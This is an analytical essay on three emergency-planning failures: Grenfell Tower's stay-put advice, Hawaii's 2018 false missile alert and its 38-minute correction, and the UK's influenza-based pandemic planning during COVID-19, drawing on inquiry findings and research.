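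Call handlers give trapped callers what the brigade calls fire survival guidance. They stay on the line, help the caller find the room with the least smoke and pass the flat number to the crews. The BBC's *Grenfell* recounts the first fire survival call Sarah Russell ever took. She spent 55 minutes on the phone to a 12-year-old girl and hung up only when the line went silent.

*Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 55*, by Heath, reports that the number of calls soon overwhelmed the people on shift. At 02.35 Joanne Smith, a senior manager in the control room, decided with a colleague to start telling callers to leave, according to *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 56*, by Apps and Heath. This could help only the people the handlers could reach by phone. Twelve minutes later Roe's officers withdrew the advice to stay put for everyone, but it was too late for a managed evacuation.

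Moore-Bick concluded that commanders should have ordered an evacuation between 01.30 and 01.50, so the change of advice at 02.47 came 57 to 77 minutes late. Lane thought the stay-put strategy had effectively failed by 01.26, according to Inside Housing's *Stay put failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave*.

### What held up the decision

The brigade had no plan for evacuating the tower. In February 2014 the government had published guidance that required fire services to prepare and train for a partial or total evacuation in case compartmentation failed. In the brigade's database entry for Grenfell, the box for a contingency plan, dated October 2009, was empty. The entry also listed the tower as having 20 floors instead of 25, counting the basement, and contained no floor plans, although an officer had noted in 2015 that crews needed them.

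Eleven weeks before the fire, the brigade assured Londoners in its safety plan that crews could look up a tower's layout on the way to a fire. For Grenfell, this part of the plan was close to what Lee Clarke called a fantasy document. Moore-Bick thought the gaps in the database were inexcusable, but he found no reliable evidence that the wrong or missing information had materially hindered the rescue. The lack of any evacuation plan is harder to dismiss, because evacuating Grenfell would have needed some planning.

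Lane pointed out that with no alarm to sound, firefighters would probably have had to use loudhailers, emergency calls and knocks on doors. The 20 floors above the third had six flats each, so four pairs of firefighters spending a minute at each door would have needed roughly half an hour, not counting the climb. The air in a standard breathing set lasts about that long. At 01.30 there were 30 firefighters at the scene, and nine had gone into the tower. A commander could have done better by having call handlers ring residents back and asking people on their way out to wake their neighbours. But a commander who had to work all this out at the scene could easily have used up the twenty minutes between 01.30 and 01.50.

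The commanders before Roe do not seem to have reached that problem. Moore-Bick found that none of them had been able to conceive of compartmentation failing throughout a building. Apps reports in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54* that Dowden had no training in when to abandon the advice, and that a witness called evacuation "something of a blind spot". Inside Housing quotes Moore-Bick's description of stay put as "an article of faith" in the brigade. He also noticed a reluctance to believe that any building could break the regulations.

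Yet people in the brigade knew that cladding could burn like this, and they had a presentation on fires in the façades of tall buildings. BSR Team 1, lawyers for bereaved families, survivors and residents, argued that firefighters were ignorant of construction risks that their own organisation knew about. The presentation supports them on this point, though they were arguing for their clients. Moore-Bick did not blame Dowden's crew for failing to spot the material on a visit, but he thought the brigade could and should have asked the tower's managers what the cladding was made of.

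Poor communication kept the control room and the commanders at the scene from combining what they knew. The control room had reports of smoke on the upper floors, and the commanders could see the outside of the building. To pass on a flat number, a call handler typed a message, a radio operator read it to someone at the scene, and that person had to get it to the crews inside, who worked from a forward post on the stairs. The inquiry found communication failures between the control room and the scene, between the forward post and the commander, and among the commanders. As a result, the commanders did not know how far the fire had spread inside or whether crews were reaching the people who had called.

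Commanders also had no agreed point at which to abandon the advice. Moore-Bick's test was whether the fire was out of control and compartmentation had extensively failed while evacuation was still possible. A commander could apply this without knowing anything about polyethylene, much as a reactor crew can protect the core without knowing which pipe has broken. But he formulated the test after the fire, and waiting to be more certain that the fire is out of control and compartmentation has failed leaves less time to evacuate.

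A standing instruction is hard to withdraw partly because nobody has to decide to give it. A call handler who tells one person to stay in a flat, with smoke outside the door and crews on the way, may well be giving the best advice for that person. But forty such calls can add up to a policy for the whole building that nobody chose. Ending it takes a deliberate decision, and the officer who makes it may feel responsible for anyone who then dies on the stairs. The new message also contradicts what the same control room told callers a few minutes earlier. Correcting a false alarm should be easier, but officials in Hawaii took 38 minutes to do it in 2018.

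### Lakanal House

The brigade had faced a smaller version of the problem eight years earlier. On 3 July 2009 a fire started on the ninth floor of Lakanal House, a 14-storey block in south London. It spread up to the twelfth floor and down to the fifth, and within half an hour smoke had reached the staircase and many of the flats. Six people died, three of them children.

The brigade's 2012 review found that control room call handlers had expected crews to reach callers quickly, because in their experience crews nearly always did. When callers mentioned smoke in the corridor, some handlers may have advised them to shelter without first asking about other ways out. The reviewers recognised that leaving could also be fatal, and wanted handlers to keep reassessing each call. They also found that the control room received little information about the progress of rescues.

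In the five years to 2009, there were 77 fire survival calls among 728,770 emergency calls, or about 15 a year. The control room had six teams of 16 people, so one person could expect such a call only about once in six years. Nobody becomes good at a difficult task with so little practice, and regular exercises were the obvious substitute for real calls.

The brigade did rewrite its policies, and in 2013 it introduced boards for recording people who needed rescue. Each board had a template with space for seven people. That would have been enough for Lakanal House, where there had been four fire survival calls, but it was far too few for Grenfell. The coroner was satisfied enough with the brigade's work in 2013 to make no recommendations about training call handlers or about communication between the control room and the scene.

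The inquiry was much harsher in its Phase 2 report of September 2024. It found that the brigade had understood the lessons of Lakanal House but had failed to "implement any effective response", as The Independent reports. Among other things, the brigade should have made better use of what it knew about modern building materials and regularly trained call handlers to deal with many fire survival calls at once. Four of the handlers on duty during the Grenfell fire had also taken calls from Lakanal House, but they still had no way to use that experience to order an evacuation.

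The brigade could have used the review's figures to set a rule for when commanders must consider evacuation. Fire survival calls were so rare that an officer described four from a single fire as "unique". If the rule had applied once callers on three different floors reported that they could not get out, it would hardly ever have affected an ordinary fire. At Grenfell it would have applied, or come close to applying, by 01.30. Control room staff could have counted the calls without seeing the building and alerted the commander with a single message.

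### Was the staircase any safer?

The best defence of the commanders is that an evacuation could have killed many people. Grenfell had one staircase, and residents coming down it would have met firefighters carrying heavy equipment up. Crews also have to open doors to run their hoses, which lets smoke through. Some residents were children, and others could not have managed the stairs alone. An officer who ordered everyone out at 01.30 would have sent people from flats still free of smoke into a smoky staircase.

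Moore-Bick accepted that the risks of evacuation were serious for residents and firefighters, but judged them smaller than the risk of leaving people where they were. At 01.30 the smoke in the stairs was worse at some levels than others, but people could still get down, and 112 had already left the tower. The fire was coming in through the windows, and there was little prospect that crews could reach everyone who stayed in time. He thought it likely that a prompt evacuation would have saved many more lives.

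I find this convincing, although it is impossible to know how many lives an earlier evacuation could have saved. The residents who had left by 01.30 may have lived lower down or been more mobile than those who remained, so their escape is weaker evidence that a family with small children on the twentieth floor could have got out. Moore-Bick also acknowledged that he had heard no expert evidence on whether the commanders should have evacuated the tower. But the argument about the staircase was weaker when he thought they should have acted than it was later in the night. Roe told people to leave when the stairs were more dangerous than they had been an hour earlier, because the flats had become even more dangerous.

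In *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 1 report published*, the Fire Brigades Union instead blamed the companies and public authorities that had allowed flammable material on the building, and refused to let its members become scapegoats. Lane likewise thought it unreasonable to expect a fire brigade to make up fully for combustible cladding on a tower, especially when nobody had told it the cladding was there. Both points bear on who caused the disaster, but they do not settle what the commanders should have done at 01.30. Moore-Bick judged that by what the commanders knew or should have known at the time. He praised the crews' courage and attributed the main failure before Roe's arrival to command.

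### Evacuation rules by 2026

Many British tower blocks still have a stay-put policy, and there are good reasons to keep it where compartmentation is sound. After the fire, many owners of blocks with dangerous cladding switched to evacuating everyone at once, using new alarms or patrols to alert residents. The Fire Safety (England) Regulations 2022, which took effect in January 2023, require those responsible for high-rise blocks to give the fire service floor plans and information about the materials in the outer walls. These requirements address two problems at Grenfell, where plans were missing and nobody asked about the cladding.

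Further regulations came into force in England on 6 April 2026. They aim to help people who would have difficulty getting out alone, and they require an emergency evacuation plan for each building they cover, according to Northamptonshire Fire and Rescue Service's *The Fire Safety (Residential Evacuation Plans) (England) Regulations 2025*. Gowling WLG's *Residential PEEPs* explains that the regulations apply to buildings at least 18 metres high that contain two or more homes, and to some others. Owners, managing agents and anyone else who controls the building are responsible for complying. The London Fire Brigade (2026) has set up secure systems to receive information about residents, so that crews can know before they arrive who may need carrying.

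According to Lincolnshire County Council, the personal plans cover only residents who give explicit consent and whose flat is their only or main home. Requiring consent protects privacy, but crews cannot treat the list as complete, because it omits residents who decline and visitors who would need help, such as someone with a broken leg.

A building's evacuation plan can set out how people would leave, but a commander still has to decide when to tell them to go, and the message has to reach them. Since December 2022, government guidance has recommended that new blocks of flats more than 18 metres high have an evacuation alert system, which firefighters can use to sound an alarm in some or all of the flats. Many older towers have no such system, so crews there would still depend on telephones, loudhailers and knocking on doors.

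## Hawaii's 2018 missile alert and the missing correction

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday, 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was approaching. There was no missile. An officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had sent the alert during a drill. Colleagues realised the mistake within a minute or two, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same alert system.

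The agency in Hawaii had prepared a message for a missile attack but none for a false alarm. Correcting the alert did not require weighing one danger against another, as withdrawing the stay-put advice at Grenfell Tower had, because the agency knew that nobody was in danger.

### A drill with the real message in it

The agency had started preparing for a missile attack in 2017, when tension with North Korea was high. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) described the drill to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks and was investigating the alert.

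At 8:05 a.m. the outgoing supervisor called the incoming shift, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a launch. The supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included wording from the public alert for a real attack, such as "this is not a drill". The incoming supervisor had misunderstood who was taking part and was not there to oversee the drill.

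One officer picked the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software displayed the same "are you sure" prompt it used for tests, without showing the text again, and the officer clicked "yes".

In a written statement, the officer claimed to have heard only "this is not a drill" and to have believed the threat was real. Wiley could not judge whether this was true because the officer refused to speak to the FCC. The answer affects which remedy would work, because a clearer menu would help someone who chose the wrong line by accident but would not stop someone who thought a missile was coming. Requiring a second officer to approve the alert would probably have stopped it in either case, since the others in the room knew it was an exercise.

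### What the agency had rehearsed

*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), a report prepared for the state, describes the agency's 20-step missile checklist. In the first five minutes, staff had to sound the sirens, send the alert, contact the counties and secure their own building. The drill stopped there, at step 7. Staff simulated most of these steps but used the actual alert software, so one wrong choice could send an alert to the whole state.

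The checklist's last three steps covered the end of the threat, for example if Pacific Command found the missile would miss. They included updating leaders but not the public. Staff had practised the checklist 26 times. The agency's planners had already noticed that it needed an all-clear message, but nobody had written one, and a formal review of three exercises in December did not raise the problem.

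*All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), written for the governor, reviewed the agency's wider preparations. Hara found that the agency had begun siren tests and missile drills before finishing a plan, contrary to its own all-hazards approach. The plan had little detail on where people should shelter and no procedure for deciding when to send an all-clear or a false-alarm message. The checklist required staff to leave the media to the public information officer but had no step for calling that person. Hara concluded that the agency was ready for natural and man-made disasters, except for an attack by a nuclear-capable missile.

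The alert itself was ready to send. *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, reproduces the text sent to phones: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

The longer version for radio and television told people indoors to keep away from windows, and drivers to pull over and find a building or lie on the floor. It also promised, "We will announce when the threat has ended," but nobody had drafted that announcement.

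### The 38 minutes

Wiley's timeline makes it possible to divide up the delay.

| Time | Minutes | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 to 8:12 | 5 | Realised the mistake and cancelled the alert |
| 8:12 to 8:27 | 15 | Told counties and broadcasters, answered calls and posted on social media |
| 8:27 to 8:31 | 4 | Chose a type of message and spoke to FEMA |
| 8:31 to 8:45 | 14 | Wrote and sent the correction |

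The cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from repeating the alert and prevented it from reaching phones that had been switched off or out of range. It did not remove the alert from phones that had already received it or send them a correction.

Staff then used slower means to correct the mistake, telephoning officials and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed the agency's lines. According to Oliveira, a local news organisation sent a correction through its app at 8:19, about a minute before the agency posted one on Twitter. Governor David Ige shared the agency's post at 8:24, 15 minutes after he learned that the alert was false. He later explained the delay by saying that he had not known his Twitter password.

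The agency could have sent the correction without anyone's permission. Oliveira found that staff mistakenly believed they had to consult FEMA, which runs the national system that passes alerts to phones and broadcasters. Staff later told DHS OIG that they had known they could act alone, but wanted advice because the first alert had been so serious. An agency official had earlier written of "getting authorization" from FEMA, and FEMA asked the official to change this to a request for advice. FEMA's wording was legally accurate, but the original wording is probably better evidence of what staff believed that morning.

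The consultation with FEMA explains little of the delay. Staff first tried to reach the agency at 8:26 and got no answer. They got through at 8:30, and after 45 seconds everyone on the call agreed on what to send. However, the Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that officials had begun researching how to retract the alert immediately after it went out.

Part of their difficulty was choosing an event code, which identifies the type of alert to broadcasting equipment. They settled on "civil emergency message", a general code that US authorities had used for 198 phone alerts since 2012. Courtney Harrington, who chaired Hawaii's emergency communications committee, was impatient with the search for the right code. "Who cares? Pick one," he said in TV Technology's *Missile Launch False Alarm Reveals Warning System Flaws*.

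Harrington was right about that morning, when almost any code would have worked. But general labels can confuse people in other cases, as the DHS Office of Inspector General found with a winter storm alert in Georgia that referred to a civil emergency.

### How people reacted on Twitter

*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) is a study of the public response, conducted for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers searched for tweets about the alert in two 38-minute periods, one before the correction and one after it, and sorted them by theme. They found 5,880 tweets in the first period and 8,650 in the second.

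Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, checked whether it was genuine and expressed fear and other emotions. Afterward they still shared information and emotions, but they also began to denounce the mistake, express distrust of the authorities and complain that they had not known what to do.

This last complaint fits Hara's finding that the plan offered little on shelter. The study can't show how much of the anger came from the false alert and how much from the delay, because people had experienced both by the time the second period began. Twitter users also aren't representative of a state's population, and their tweets are a poor guide to how many people took shelter.

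### Five parts of a warning

Researchers have found that when a warning leaves out something important, people tend to look for the missing information before they act, which uses up time they may need to protect themselves. The Warning Response Model therefore lists five elements a warning should include: the source, the hazard and its impact, the place, the time and the action to take. Sutton, Walpole and colleagues use this model as their starting point in *Content Mapping*.

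The table compares the Hawaii messages with this list.

| Element | Phone alert | Broadcast alert | Phone correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | None | US Pacific Command | None |
| Hazard and impact | A missile, but no impact | A missile that may hit land or sea | No missile threat |
| Place | Hawaii | Hawaii | Hawaii |
| Time | Only "inbound" and "immediate" | Within minutes | None |
| Action | Seek shelter | Detailed advice for people indoors, outdoors and driving | None |

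Neither phone message named its sender. By 8:45, someone sheltering in a bathtub had received two contradictory messages on the same phone, and nothing in the second showed that it came from a more reliable source than the first.

The alert omitted information partly because phone alerts at the time could hold only 90 characters. This one used 88, including 20 for "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." Such omissions were common nationwide. In *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023) found that only 8.5% of the phone alerts they examined had all five elements. The source and the time were missing most often. Alerts of up to 360 characters, which phones can now receive, were more likely to be complete.

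Completeness is a useful standard, but the five elements do not always matter equally. In an experiment using a wildfire and a chemical release, Sutton and her team compared a complete message with versions that lacked the source, the hazard, the place, the time or the guidance. The effect of an omission depended on the missing element and the hazard. An alert writer who is short of space therefore can't rely on one ranking of the elements for every emergency.

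### Building messages from a library

Few duty officers can write a good warning from scratch while a fire approaches. *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) provides prepared wording for 48 hazards, including weather, technological failures, disease and human attacks. It contains statements about the hazards' impacts and 112 statements about protective action. Each hazard has writing prompts and an example template, with one version for before the event and another for during or after it where both make sense.

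The method divides a message into parts that stay the same and parts that change. An invented alert might read: "Harbor County Fire: Chlorine leak in Westside. Breathing the gas can kill. Go indoors now and close windows. Next update 3:30 p.m." For a tsunami in the same place, the writer would keep the structure, sender and place, change the time, and take the hazard, its impact and the action from the library, because those three have to change together.

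Someone writing an alert from a template still has to add local facts. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* gives a sample wildfire alert that sends people south on Highway 15 and warns that fire has blocked Mountain Road. A template can include a blank for the route, but the writer has to know where the fire is to fill it in.

The researchers built the library by analysing existing content and having subject experts check the statements and the wording of protective actions. These checks can catch wrong or unclear advice, but they do not measure how much time the library saves in an emergency or how many people follow the resulting message. The experiment on missing elements partly supports the library's structure, but a realistic trial would also have to time officers writing alerts with and without the library.

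### Fast warnings and slow corrections

The Hawaii incident gives a rough idea of how much time prepared wording can save. The officer sent the stored alert about two minutes after the drill call began. The correction went out 14 minutes after an official logged in to write it, although the phone version was only 15 words long. The comparison is not quite fair, because the official was working remotely and also had to prepare a broadcast version, but a stored correction would surely have gone out sooner.

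Prepared wording also made the mistake easier. Wiley pointed out that the stored templates let an officer click through without paying enough attention to the text. The recording that started the drill even included the wording of the real alert. A message that staff can send in seconds needs a check that works even if the sender has misunderstood the situation, such as a second person's approval. This would slightly delay the warning in a real attack, when minutes count, but a second officer was already in the room.

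The larger weakness is that a message library covers only the messages someone thought to write. A person drafting messages for a radiological attack may think of a bomb but not of radioactive poison in a pot of tea, as in London in 2006. Adding scenarios helps up to a point, but Hawaii needed a message retracting its own alert. Such a message is unusually easy to prepare because it hardly depends on the hazard. One template stating who sent the alert, that it was a mistake, that there is no danger and that people can leave shelter would work for a missile, a flood or a chemical leak.

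The need for a correction was also foreseeable. According to DHS OIG, Monterey Park, California, once sent a live message instead of a test and could not cancel it with its software. Anyone drafting a warning could ask what the agency would have to send next if the danger passed, the advice changed or the warning was wrong. *The Post-Alert Lexicon*, by Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, has since provided content for messages that follow an alert.

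### Changes since 2018

Hawaii's emergency management agency quickly created a correction template, required two officers to approve every alert or test, and told staff to notify supervisors before drills. By 24 January it had added an "all clear" option to the alert menu. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, released that April, concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

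*Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018) gave a Senate hearing a preview of the FCC's nonbinding recommendations. The FCC recommended that agencies have written procedures for false alerts, send corrections over the same systems as the original message, and keep test software separate from live software. The FCC also proposed changes to its rules on state alert plans, which covered how to send an alert but did not specifically require procedures for preventing or correcting a false one.

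FEMA had recommended since 2015 that alert software let users preview and cancel messages. After the inspector general's review, it agreed to require these functions, along with training from the software vendors, and aimed to do so by October 2019. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues for standardising phone alerts. In 2026 the FCC set out further steps to modernise the national alerting systems, which thousands of authorities can now use.

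Hawaii gave up its missile warning programme. The Hawaii Department of Defense (2019) told the state legislature that the agency no longer had a specific procedure for a missile alert and would handle one under its general procedure for rare emergencies.

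## The UK's influenza plan and COVID-19

Unlike the attack that Hawaii's planners had prepared for, which never came, the pandemic that the UK's planners had prepared for did come, but with a coronavirus instead of influenza. They had expected a new respiratory infection to arrive from abroad, spread in waves and fill the hospitals, as COVID-19 did in 2020. They had also expected to have drugs for it, and had decided that nobody could stop it spreading.

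Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into how the UK handled COVID-19, concluded in *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". That is true, but the decision not to try to stop the spread may have mattered more than which virus the country prepared for.

### Planning to cope with influenza

The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* followed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which was so mild that the department wanted officials to be able to scale the response down as well as up. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also adopted the strategy, and nobody updated it before 2020.

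UK planners assumed the disease would be a new type of influenza A. Symptoms would start one to four days after infection, and adults would stay infectious for up to five days after symptoms began. A vaccine would take at least four to six months, but doctors would have antiviral drugs from the start.

The drafters built the plan on a "reasonable worst case", the worst version of the risk that they considered plausible. Half the population would fall ill, and 2.5% of those people would die. With the UK's 2020 population of about 67 million, that means

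67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

The estimated death toll leaves out anything doctors or officials might do to reduce it. A 2016 risk assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) later published, also left out countermeasures, on the grounds that their effect would depend on the virus. The department thought such a severe pandemic improbable and asked local planners to prepare to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, perhaps half of them within three weeks. At the upper end, that is about 52,000 extra deaths a week, compared with about 12,000 deaths in a normal week.

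The plan was to cope with pandemic influenza because the drafters thought that trying to halt it would be "a waste of public health resources and capacity". They cited modelling in which a 90% cut in air travel to the UK delayed the peak by only one or two weeks. The delay is short because epidemics initially grow exponentially. If cases double every three or four days, keeping out nine infected travellers in ten sets the epidemic back by about 3.3 doublings, or 10 to 13 days. This gains little if the country is only waiting for a vaccine, but it is more useful if officials use the time to build up testing.

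At first, health officials would test suspected cases, trace their contacts and ask people with the virus to isolate. Once there was sustained community transmission, meaning cases with no known link to earlier ones, the health service would concentrate on treatment. A telephone and online service would get antivirals to large numbers of patients.

The stockpiles matched this approach. The government held two antivirals, in case the virus became resistant to one, and antibiotics for the bacterial infections that often follow influenza. It also had masks and respirators for health and care workers, but none for the public, because the drafters saw little evidence that masks helped outside hospitals. They also assumed that the government would not restrict large gatherings, which they thought might help morale.

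The Department of Health's *UK Pandemic Influenza Communications Strategy 2012* (2012) included draft messages for the public. These advised people to wash their hands, keep cold remedies at home and help neighbours who fell ill. Anyone infected was to stay at home, keep warm and drink plenty of fluids. Healthy people were to carry on as normal for as long as possible, so none of the suggested messages told them to stay at home. The Cabinet Office would alert other departments and work with health officials on short briefings for those departments to use.

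### Where the assumptions failed

People with COVID-19 could pass it on before they had symptoms, and some never had any. The influenza planners had noted that people with few or no symptoms might spread influenza, but this made little difference to a plan that accepted widespread infection. It mattered much more once the government was trying to prevent infections, because advice for ill people to stay at home did not cover those who were infected but felt well.

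Testing only people with symptoms had the same weakness. Between mid-March and mid-April 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes under rules that did not require tests for those without symptoms. Some of those patients, or the staff caring for them, could have unknowingly carried the virus into a home.

Spread without symptoms also makes contact tracing harder, but COVID-19 gave tracers longer to find contacts before they infected others, because symptoms typically appeared about five days after infection, compared with two or three for influenza. However, the UK had very few tracers. In February 2020 the government's scientific advisers recorded that Public Health England, the agency responsible, could cope with five new cases a week, which would mean isolating about 800 contacts. On 12 March the government stopped routine tracing in the community. Under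 the influenza plan, it would have ended at about the same point even with more staff.

The planned service also had no antiviral to distribute. Trials had not yet found a drug that reduced deaths from COVID-19, so in the first wave the main way to save lives, apart from hospital care, was to prevent infection. The influenza plan did not expect a vaccine in the first wave either, but manufacturers had an established process for making influenza vaccines. No coronavirus vaccine for people had ever reached the market, and in March 2020 nobody knew whether one would work. The UK gave its first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial that December.

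The influenza stockpile of protective equipment was useful but had no gowns, although in 2019 advisers had recommended adding them. Hospitals soon ran short. Advice on masks for the public also changed. The 2011 plan had explained that surgical masks mainly catch particles from the wearer. This makes them useful when people don't know they are infected. In England, face coverings became compulsory on public transport in June 2020 and in shops in July.

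### What Cygnus and Alice tested

The government ran exercises on both kinds of virus in 2016. Exercise Alice, in February, was a one-day discussion of how the health system would cope with an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of the people known to have caught it. Davies (2016), then England's chief medical officer, commissioned it because of an outbreak that one traveller had started in South Korea the previous year. Andrew Riley (2016), a Welsh public health official, pointed out to colleagues that the South Korean outbreak had reached 186 patients across 16 hospitals, and argued that MERS could be very infectious in some circumstances.

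Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) set out 12 actions. Participants wanted better data collection on patients' contacts, a plan for community testing, and options for quarantining people who had been exposed. They also discussed supplies of protective equipment. When later asked what had become of each action, UKHSA (2023), the agency that replaced Public Health England, said several had been outside its predecessor's remit. It pointed to guidance on investigating MERS, managing suspected cases and advising travellers. This guidance helps doctors deal with individual patients, but it does not provide the staff or laboratories needed to trace thousands of people.

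According to The London Economic, the government later insisted that Alice "was not a coronavirus pandemic preparedness exercise", because MERS spreads less easily than COVID-19. Alice did deal with an outbreak rather than a pandemic, but its participants discussed how to trace contacts and whom to quarantine, questions that officials had to answer four years later with much less time.

Cygnus was far larger. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) describes a three-day pandemic influenza exercise in October 2016 with about 950 participants. They concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and were especially worried about social care and the number of bodies. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, near its peak, so participants could not practise the early decisions about testing, tracing and containment, which the plan treated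 as a brief preliminary.

The influenza plan had fallen short even in Cygnus, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic. Officials started work on the gaps, but some of this work stalled when the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

### A gap between two scenarios

Before 2020, the government's risk assessments contained only two worst cases for human infectious disease. Hallett gives the figures:

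| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new disease | People made ill by another new disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

Planners had based the smaller scenario on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. In the 2019 version, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control such an outbreak. The larger scenario involved millions of patients and no serious attempt to contain the virus. The two scenarios therefore gave nobody a reason to build a tracing system for a very large outbreak.

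The UK may not have had much of a plan for the smaller scenario either. Risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for this plan but received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use, in 2003 for SARS and in 2014 for MERS. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

She rejected the claim that COVID-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan", since SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government secretariat responsible for the risk assessments, testified that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff did not have the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. Her objection is fair against writing 20 detailed plans but weak against adding one scenario for a new virus that spreads like influenza and has no treatment,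 particularly as the drafters could have reused most of the existing work.

Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018, told the inquiry that the government had planned to deal with a disaster when it should have tried to prevent one, and that this was a much bigger mistake than choosing to plan for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, but he had also been responsible for it for 18 months before the pandemic. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer during the pandemic, agreed that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but thought it was still sensible to have a practical plan for when everything else failed.

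Hancock's argument is still persuasive. If a severe influenza had arrived in 2020, ministers would have had a plan that matched the virus and allowed for hundreds of thousands of deaths. It is hard to believe they would have kept football grounds open while hospitals turned patients away. They would probably have improvised restrictions too, without having studied the costs beforehand.

The inquiry's second main report, in November 2025, dealt with the decisions themselves and called the response "too little, too late". It described February 2020 as a lost month. Citing modelling, it estimated that locking down on 16 March instead of 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Earlier and milder restrictions might have avoided a full lockdown.

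The inquiry found that the slogan "Stay home, protect the NHS, save lives" had been effective in getting people to comply. Officials wrote it in March 2020 because the influenza messages were no use for this purpose. Its simplicity made it work, but also created a risk that someone with chest pains might think protecting the National Health Service (NHS) meant staying away from it. Later rules varied by place and changed often, and many people could not keep track of them.

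### The parts that carried over

Officials summed up the influenza plan's adaptability as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The plan itself, written in 2011, made the more modest claim that it could be adapted for another infectious disease, and gave SARS in health care settings as its example. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that a response designed for influenza had not worked well for a different respiratory virus.

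Some of the influenza preparations helped in the response to COVID-19. The stockpile gave hospitals and care homes masks and gloves while the government searched for more. After Cygnus, officials had drafted a pandemic influenza bill, which they used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act. Parliament passed the Act in four sitting days in March 2020. The arrangements for giving ministers scientific advice were also ready, although Hallett found that pre-pandemic advice had often suffered from groupthink.

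Research may be the best example of influenza planning that helped with COVID-19. The 2011 strategy called for scientists to design studies and get them approved in advance, so that they could start as soon as a new virus appeared. One was a trial of steroids for pandemic influenza. In 2020 its lead researcher helped run the RECOVERY trial, which found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. The idea carried over because steroids calm the body's inflammatory reaction rather than attack a particular virus. Antivirals for influenza could not be adapted this way.

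Hallett also approved of the strategy's objectives, which included limiting harm to society and the economy. But she found that the government had virtually abandoned the strategy when the pandemic arrived. Ministers then imposed a lockdown whose side effects nobody had assessed in advance.

### South Korea after MERS

The South Korean outbreak that led to Exercise Alice killed 38 people. The government at first refused to name the affected hospitals, and people kept visiting them. Afterwards it strengthened its disease control agency and changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. Contact tracers also gained access to patients' phone locations and card payments.

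In December 2019, South Korean specialists held an exercise in which a family returned from China with unexplained pneumonia. The specialists worked out how to identify an unknown coronavirus and test for it. The country's first COVID-19 case appeared the following month. Officials called in test manufacturers within a week and approved the first commercial kit on 4 February. By 12 March, when the UK stopped community tracing, South Korea had tested more than 200,000 people and the UK about 30,000.

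South Korea had about 900 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020, without a national lockdown. The UK, with less than a third more people, had more than 70,000. Differences in counting cannot explain such a large gap, but preparation does not explain all of it either. South Koreans were quicker to wear masks, the country has no open land border, and many early cases were among fairly young members of one church. South Korea's contact tracing also reduced privacy, because officials published patients' movements in enough detail that neighbours could sometimes identify them.

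South Korea had prepared for a coronavirus, but COVID-19 still differed from MERS, which had spread mainly inside hospitals and from people who were visibly ill. South Korea benefited from having tests, tracers and legal powers that it could redirect quickly. It was also lucky that COVID-19 resembled its previous emergency. The same system would have achieved less against an influenza with a two-day incubation period, because tracers would have had much less time.

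### The plan, resources, law and timing

Even if the UK had replaced its influenza strategy with a perfect coronavirus plan in January 2020, contact tracers could have handled only a few cases a week. The strategy had a bigger effect over the previous eight years, when it influenced what the government bought and did without, and which exercises it ran. With a different plan in 2011, or a serious response to Exercise Alice in 2016, the country could have entered the pandemic with more laboratories and trained tracers.

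Germany had also planned mainly for influenza, but about 9,000 people had died of COVID-19 there by the end of June 2020, compared with more than 40,000 in the UK. Germany had more intensive care beds and many more laboratories able to run the tests. It also responded earlier in its epidemic, so laboratories do not account for the whole difference. The UK's results are therefore hard to blame on its influenza plan alone. Hallett found that British health and care services had been running close to or beyond capacity in normal times, and that poor health had left many people more vulnerable.

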